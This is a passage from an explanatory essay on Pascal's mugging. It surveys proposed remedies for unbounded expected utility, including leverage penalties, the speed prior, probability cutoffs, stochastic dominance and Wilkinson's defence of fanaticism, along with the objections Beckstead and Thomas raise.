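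Limiting utility also doesn't stop unlikely hypotheses from determining the choice. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a utopia whose historians can't quite rule out a conspiracy to hide a terrible past. Suppose the good history contains 10^14 happy lives and the terrible one the equivalent of 10^10. If the probability of a conspiracy is 1 in 10,000, an agent with bounded utility would prefer an option that creates a million happy lives only if the conspiracy is real to one that creates a billion only if it is not.

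There is nevertheless an argument for a limit that doesn't involve muggers. Suppose an agent with unbounded utility holds a ticket for one St. Petersburg game, with payoffs in units of utility. Whatever finite amount it wins, it would prefer a ticket to a second, unplayed game, even though the two tickets were equally good before the first game was played. Beckstead and Thomas prove that a similar problem affects every transitive view on which any chance, however small, is better than a sure thing if the payoff is large enough. Such a view must violate one of two plausible principles. The first is that one gamble is better than a second if it is better than every possible result of the second. The other is that an option is at least as good as another if it turns out at least as well whatever happens.

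### A penalty on having so much influence

Robin Hanson proposed changing the prior instead. If the fates of N people depend on a few decisions, very few of those people can make those decisions. In *Pascal's Muggle* (2013), Yudkowsky illustrates this with rough numbers, supposing that at most ten people share responsibility for any one outcome and that each person's fate depends on at most ten such outcomes. A randomly chosen person then has at most a 100/N chance of being responsible for the fates of N people. Multiplying this chance by N lives gives at most 100 expected lives, whether N is a million or 3↑↑↑3.

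This "leverage penalty" alone doesn't make the sum converge. There are infinitely many possible values of N, and if each contributes one expected life, the total is infinite. Yudkowsky therefore also keeps the usual complexity penalty. A hypothesis with weight 2^−K then contributes at most 100 × 2^−K lives, and the whole sum is at most 100.

Yudkowsky's main objection is that the penalty seems to forbid belief even on strong evidence. He imagines a mugger who offers to save a googolplex (10^(10^100)) of lives and tears open the sky to prove his powers. An agent whose prior is one in a googolplex would need about a googol (10^100) bits of evidence to believe him, far more than anyone could see in a lifetime. A physicist with the same prior would have to reject a simple equation that fits all the astronomical data if it implied that our descendants could create a googolplex of people.

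The objection is weaker when the stakes are smaller. Yudkowsky supposes that the future could contain 10^80 centuries of life and that its fate depends on the 10^11 humans who have lived so far. The prior probability of being one of those humans is then about 10^−68, or 226 bits. Looking around can supply enough evidence to overcome this low prior, provided that such experiences are rare elsewhere in the universe.

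For larger stakes, the agent's actions can respond to evidence even if its beliefs barely do. Let the prior probability that paying saves N lives be 1/N, and suppose the torn sky is a billion times as likely if the mugger is honest as it is otherwise. The probability rises to about 10^9/N, which is still negligible if N is 3↑↑↑3. But the expected number of lives saved rises from 1 to

N × 10^9/N = 10^9,

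so the agent pays. The decision depends on the strength of the evidence and not on the number the mugger names. Yudkowsky was uneasy about an agent who hands over the money while remaining almost certain that it will do no good.

The complexity penalty makes this agent harder to persuade. If the mugger's story takes another 100 bits to describe, the expected number of lives saved after the sky opens is 10^9 × 2^−100, or about 8 × 10^−22. The evidence would have to favour the story by about 10^30 to 1 for paying to save one life in expectation.

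Yudkowsky suggests that a person who sees the sky open should question the prior instead of merely updating it. People have limited computing power and make mistakes about what their assumptions imply, so strong evidence for something they considered almost impossible may reveal such a mistake. This advice is sensible for a person but doesn't apply to an ideal agent, which has made no such mistake.

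### The cost of locating an observer

The leverage penalty resembles one already in Solomonoff's theory. A hypothesis has to print one observer's percepts, so a program that simulates a world with N observers must also specify which one to follow. This takes about log₂ N bits, which multiplies the program's weight by 1/N. For 10^80 observers, that is 266 bits, and for 3↑↑4, about 12 trillion.

However, a program can identify the observer by description instead of by number. It can simulate a finite world, search for the person whose decisions affect the most others, and print that person's percepts. The search instruction may take only a few hundred bits, whatever the value of N. Most observers still need about log₂ N bits, because there are too few short programs to identify them all, but a short description can identify the person with extraordinary influence. Algorithmic probability therefore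 doesn't supply Hanson's penalty. To get it, we have to stipulate that each world divides its weight equally among its observers, as in the multiverse that *Pascal's Muggle* describes.

This stipulation also helps with another objection. If the penalty applied only to people with influence, a bystander could believe the mugger's offer while the mugger's target could not, even though both had seen the same evidence in the sky. Dividing the weight equally penalises the bystander too, since only a few of the N observers can be standing next to someone with that much influence.

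The penalty also works only when a large payoff requires many observers. Bostrom's mugger offers happy days to Pascal alone. The penalty would apply to this offer if we treated each day, or each moment of experience, as a separate location. But de Blanc's theorem also covers utility that depends directly on a number in a single percept. Such utility can be large without many observers or moments, so the penalty doesn't restore convergence in that case.

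### A charge for running time

One could instead use the speed prior S_Kt, which divides a program's weight by its running time. Suppose the agent's utility is the number of happy days it perceives, and a program needs at least one step to produce each day. A payoff of N days from an ℓ-bit program then takes at least N steps and adds at most

N × 2^−ℓ/N = 2^−ℓ

to the expected utility. The sum over programs is finite. A 49-bit program can still specify more days than Graham's number, but it must spend that many steps producing them.

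The penalty on running time has little effect when a program can write down the payoff as a number instead of producing it day by day. In binary, 3↑↑4 has about 12 trillion digits. Printing them takes about 12 trillion steps, which adds a penalty of about 43 bits. Even if the calculation takes a thousand times as long, the total penalty is about 53 bits, which is negligible beside a payoff of that size. If utility depends on a number in the percept, it can grow exponentially with running time, while the penalty reduces a program's weight only in proportion to running time, so the expected utility sum diverges.

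Payoffs outside the agent's percepts cause a different problem. S_Kt penalizes a program only for the steps needed to print the data, so a program can print the mugger's message and the agent's other percepts, and then simulate the 3↑↑↑↑3 victims without further penalty. Penalizing the program's entire running time would prevent this, but would give zero weight to any world that runs forever.

Penalizing computation time also counts against quantum mechanics. In general, describing n particles that each have two possible states takes 2^n numbers, and known methods of simulating them on an ordinary computer can take time exponential in n. A direct simulation of 10^80 particles would incur a penalty of about 10^80 bits. A person receiving a million bits per second would get only about 3 × 10^15 bits in a century, far too little evidence to offset that penalty. Measuring time on a quantum computer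 would avoid the penalty, but that choice of machine would assume some of the physics that the agent is supposed to learn.

### Ignoring small probabilities

Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested in 1714 treating very small probabilities as zero. An agent that ignores every hypothesis with a probability below one in a billion considers at most a billion hypotheses, so its expected utility is finite if each payoff is finite.

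A probability cutoff is problematic because the probability of an outcome depends on how finely we describe it. Suppose the cutoff is one in a million and a danger has a probability of one in 100,000. If we distinguish 1,000 equally likely ways it could happen, each has a probability of one in 100 million, and the agent ignores them all. Beckstead and Thomas make the same point about a one-half chance of ten happy years. Those years could go in countless ways, and each may have a probability below the cutoff. If a payoff is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, every exact value has probability zero.

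A universal mixture makes this problem worse because we can write it as a sum of either probabilistic hypotheses or deterministic programs. A fair-coin hypothesis might have a weight of 2^−20, or about one in a million. After 1,000 flips, each program that copies a particular continuation from its input accounts for only a small part of that weight, and the part shrinks as the continuation gets longer. A cutoff of one in a billion therefore keeps the fair-coin hypothesis if we sum over probabilistic hypotheses, but eventually discards all the programs that make it up if we sum over deterministic programs. Changing the universal machine can also move a hypothesis across the cutoff.

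Beckstead and Thomas repair the rule of ignoring small probabilities by ordering outcomes from worst to best and ignoring the extreme ends of the distribution, except to break ties. This "tail discounting" doesn't depend on how we divide outcomes of equal value, and it removes the extreme payoffs that make expected utility diverge. But it makes tiny differences near the cutoff matter enormously. If the chance of creating 10^80 lives is one trillionth of a per cent below the cutoff, it is no better than a chance slightly above the cutoff of creating one life. And if the cutoff is 0.00001, a 0.000011 chance of a large enough payoff still beats any modest payoff that is certain.

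Nicholas Smith defended probability cutoffs by arguing that real agents can't calculate probabilities with perfect precision. Since agents may ignore outcomes with probability zero, he argued, they should also be allowed to ignore those within some small margin ε of zero. *In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2020) replies that the new rule needs a margin of error too, so agents could then ignore outcomes with probabilities below 2ε, then 3ε, and eventually outcomes of any probability.

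Bradley Monton argues that a person makes too few decisions in a lifetime to count on long shots paying off. Wilkinson finds this more persuasive for personal choices than for moral ones, because many people following the same policy could together take enough long shots for some to succeed. He also distrusts the intuition behind probability cutoffs. In one experiment, many people judged an operation with a 1 per cent risk of permanent harm to be no worse than a safe one, which suggests that we tend to ignore probabilities that plainly matter.

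### Stochastic dominance against an uncertain background

Tarsney's alternative compares the probabilities of reaching each level of payoff. One option stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach each level, and more likely to reach some level. For example, on a fair coin toss, a ticket that pays $2 on tails dominates one that pays $1 on heads, although the second ticket pays more on heads. Under Tarsney's rule, an agent may choose any option that no other option dominates.

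Stochastic dominance alone is too permissive a rule, because a gamble that might save nobody never dominates the certainty of saving one life, however good its odds. Tarsney's main idea is that an agent who cares about the total value of the world should also consider its uncertainty about everything it can't affect. This background uncertainty can make a good gamble dominant.

Suppose the background value follows a Laplace distribution, a symmetrical peak with tails that fall by a factor of about 2.7 every 1,000 lives. An agent can save one life for certain or save V lives with probability p. The gamble dominates the certainty if and only if

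p ≥ (1 − e^(−1/1000)) / (1 − e^(−V/1000)).

| Lives the gamble could save | Probability at which expected values are equal | Probability at which the gamble dominates |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.3333 | 0.3337 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.0105 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.0016 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000001 | 0.0010 |
| 3↑↑4 | almost 0 | 0.0010 |

For ordinary gambles, dominance nearly agrees with expected value. But if a gamble's chance of success, p, is less than about 1 in 1,000, no payoff V is large enough to make it compulsory. To be compulsory, the gamble must give the agent a better chance than the sure option does of reaching every level of total value. At levels near or below the peak of the background distribution, saving one life for certain improves that chance a little. The gamble helps only with probability p, and beyond a certain point, increasing V adds almost nothing to the chance of reaching those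 levels.

Wider background uncertainty lowers the threshold, to about one in a billion when the scale is a billion lives. Wilkinson reports that Tarsney considers our uncertainty about life elsewhere in the universe large enough to make some gambles compulsory at probabilities of one in a billion, and probably much lower. Gambling on a claim with odds of 10^−301 could still be optional. If the background uncertainty follows a bell curve, whose tails fall off faster, the gamble never dominates the sure life.

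The rule avoids divergence because it never adds up utilities, but it permits the agent either to pay the mugger or to refuse. Tarsney welcomes this for gambles such as tiny reductions in the risk of human extinction, which he thinks we may take but need not. It gives less guidance to an agent that needs a single best action. The smooth background also fits poorly with algorithmic probability, which favours simple numbers. If the background value is exactly zero with probability 2^−20, a gamble with a chance of success smaller than 2^−20 can never dominate the sure life.

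Wilkinson objects to letting events that the choice doesn't affect matter in this way. In the example above, suppose the gamble saves a million lives with probability 0.002 and the agent is uncertain about what happened in the ancient Indus Valley. The gamble dominates, so the agent must take it. But if the agent first spent years learning exactly what happened there, the uncertainty would disappear and refusing would become permissible, whatever the research revealed. Wilkinson calls this the Indology Objection and argues that it is irrational to insist on a judgement that one knows any further information would overturn.

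### Fifty thousand trades with the devil

Beckstead and Thomas argue that no theory can avoid all the unwelcome conclusions. In their example, a dying person holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers a series of trades, each of which multiplies the years by ten and the probability of getting them by 0.999.

| Trades accepted | Years of happy life | Probability of getting them |
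|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.999 |
| 2 | 100 | 0.998 |
| 1,000 | 10^1,000 | 0.37 |
| 10,000 | 10^10,000 | 0.000045 |
| 50,000 | 10^50,000 | less than 10^−21 |

Each trade gives up a thousandth of the chance for ten times the reward, which multiplies the expected number of years of life by 9.99. Every trade therefore looks good by expected value, but someone who accepts all 50,000 will almost certainly die that night.

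Beckstead and Thomas call a theory *reckless* if, for any sure payoff and any positive probability, there is some finite payoff that is better to have at that probability than the sure payoff. A theory is *timid* if some slight reductions in probability can't be offset by any increase in payoff. A *non-transitive* theory can rank each gamble in a series above the one before it without ranking the last above the first. Any theory that is neither timid nor non-transitive is reckless, because it ranks a large enough payoff at an arbitrarily small probability above a sure payoff, through a chain of trades that each reduce the probability slightly.

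Bounded utility stops the chain of trades by making the person's preferences timid. If x years have a utility of x/(x + 100), the person accepts five trades and refuses the sixth. The sixth ticket offers a million years instead of the fifth ticket's 100,000, but its expected utility is lower, at 0.9939 compared with 0.9940.

This refusal may seem reasonable because 100,000 years is a lot to risk. Beckstead and Thomas answer with a raffle that has a 10 per cent chance of saving 1,000 lives. Suppose we change the prize so that it usually saves 10,000 lives, but in 1 per cent of wins saves only 999. Next, we raise the usual number to 100,000 and lower the other to 998. Each change seems a clear improvement, because it saves one fewer life in the rare bad case and ten times as many in all other wins. After 1,000 changes, the raffle has a 9.9 per cent chance of saving 10^1,003 lives and otherwise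 saves nobody. A timid theory implies that, in some case like this, the final raffle is not better than the first.

### Accepting long shots

Wilkinson concludes that we should accept the reckless view, which he calls fanaticism. He imagines a donor with $2,000 who can either prevent one death from malaria for certain or fund research that has a tiny chance, perhaps 1 in 10^100, of eventually bringing infinitely many happy lives into existence. He admits that choosing the research seems wrong, but argues that every way of avoiding this choice is worse.

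One of Wilkinson's arguments presents critics of fanaticism with a dilemma. Multiplying every payoff by the same number seems like it shouldn't change which gamble is better, but bounded utility violates this principle. With the formula N/(N + 10^10), an agent prefers a 90 per cent chance of saving two lives to saving one for certain. If we multiply both payoffs by 100 billion, it prefers the certainty. Critics who keep the principle must instead say that, at some point, no increase in the payoff can make up for an arbitrarily small loss of probability. Tail discounting has this consequence near its cutoff. The dilemma is strongest if value has no natural unit or zero point, as Wilkinson assumes. Someone who thinks that saving the first billion people matters in a special way can reasonably reject the scaling principle.

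The Indology Objection is less secure, because fanatics face a similar problem. An agent with a St. Petersburg ticket knows that, whatever the result, it would exchange it for a ticket to another game, but it can't conclude in advance that the other ticket is better than the one it holds. In *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, Russell (2021) examines this objection alongside Beckstead and Thomas's argument about distant galaxies. He finds that the general principles behind both are inconsistent with fanaticism, although narrower versions can still support it.

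Accepting fanaticism also has strange practical consequences. If a large enough finite payoff makes any tiny chance worth taking, an infinite payoff must too. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a future society almost certain that infinite value is impossible. Its members could build an excellent finite utopia, but if they were fanatics they would probably spend nearly all their resources looking for a way to achieve infinite value. Repeated failure wouldn't stop them unless it reduced the probability of success to exactly zero.

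Rejecting fanaticism may not be enough to avoid such behaviour. Suppose an agent is 99.9999 per cent confident in a theory with bounded utility and gives the rest of its confidence to one with unbounded utility. If it combines them by weight, its overall utility is

0.999999 × bounded utility + 0.000001 × unbounded utility,

which is also unbounded. Beckstead and Thomas derive this kind of formula from the axioms of expected utility and the assumption that the agent follows its theories whenever they all agree. An agent could avoid the result by acting only on the theory it finds most credible, but it would then ignore the other theories even when the preferred one was indifferent.

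Accepting fanaticism still doesn't settle what an agent with a universal prior should do. Wilkinson's definition compares a single long shot with a certainty, but every option open to de Blanc's agent involves infinitely many long shots, so its expected utilities still diverge. *Evaluating the Infinite* offers a partial remedy by assigning different infinite values to gambles that ordinary expected value treats alike. For example, a St. Petersburg game pays 2^n with probability 2^−n. If the game stops at a maximum payoff of X, its expected value is about log₂ X. For the unlimited game, the method replaces X with an infinite number ω, so the game is worth log₂(ω) and a one-half chance of playing it is worth half as much. But the St. Petersburg payoffs, unlike de Blanc's, follow a simple rule and are all positive, so the method may still not let his agent compare its options.
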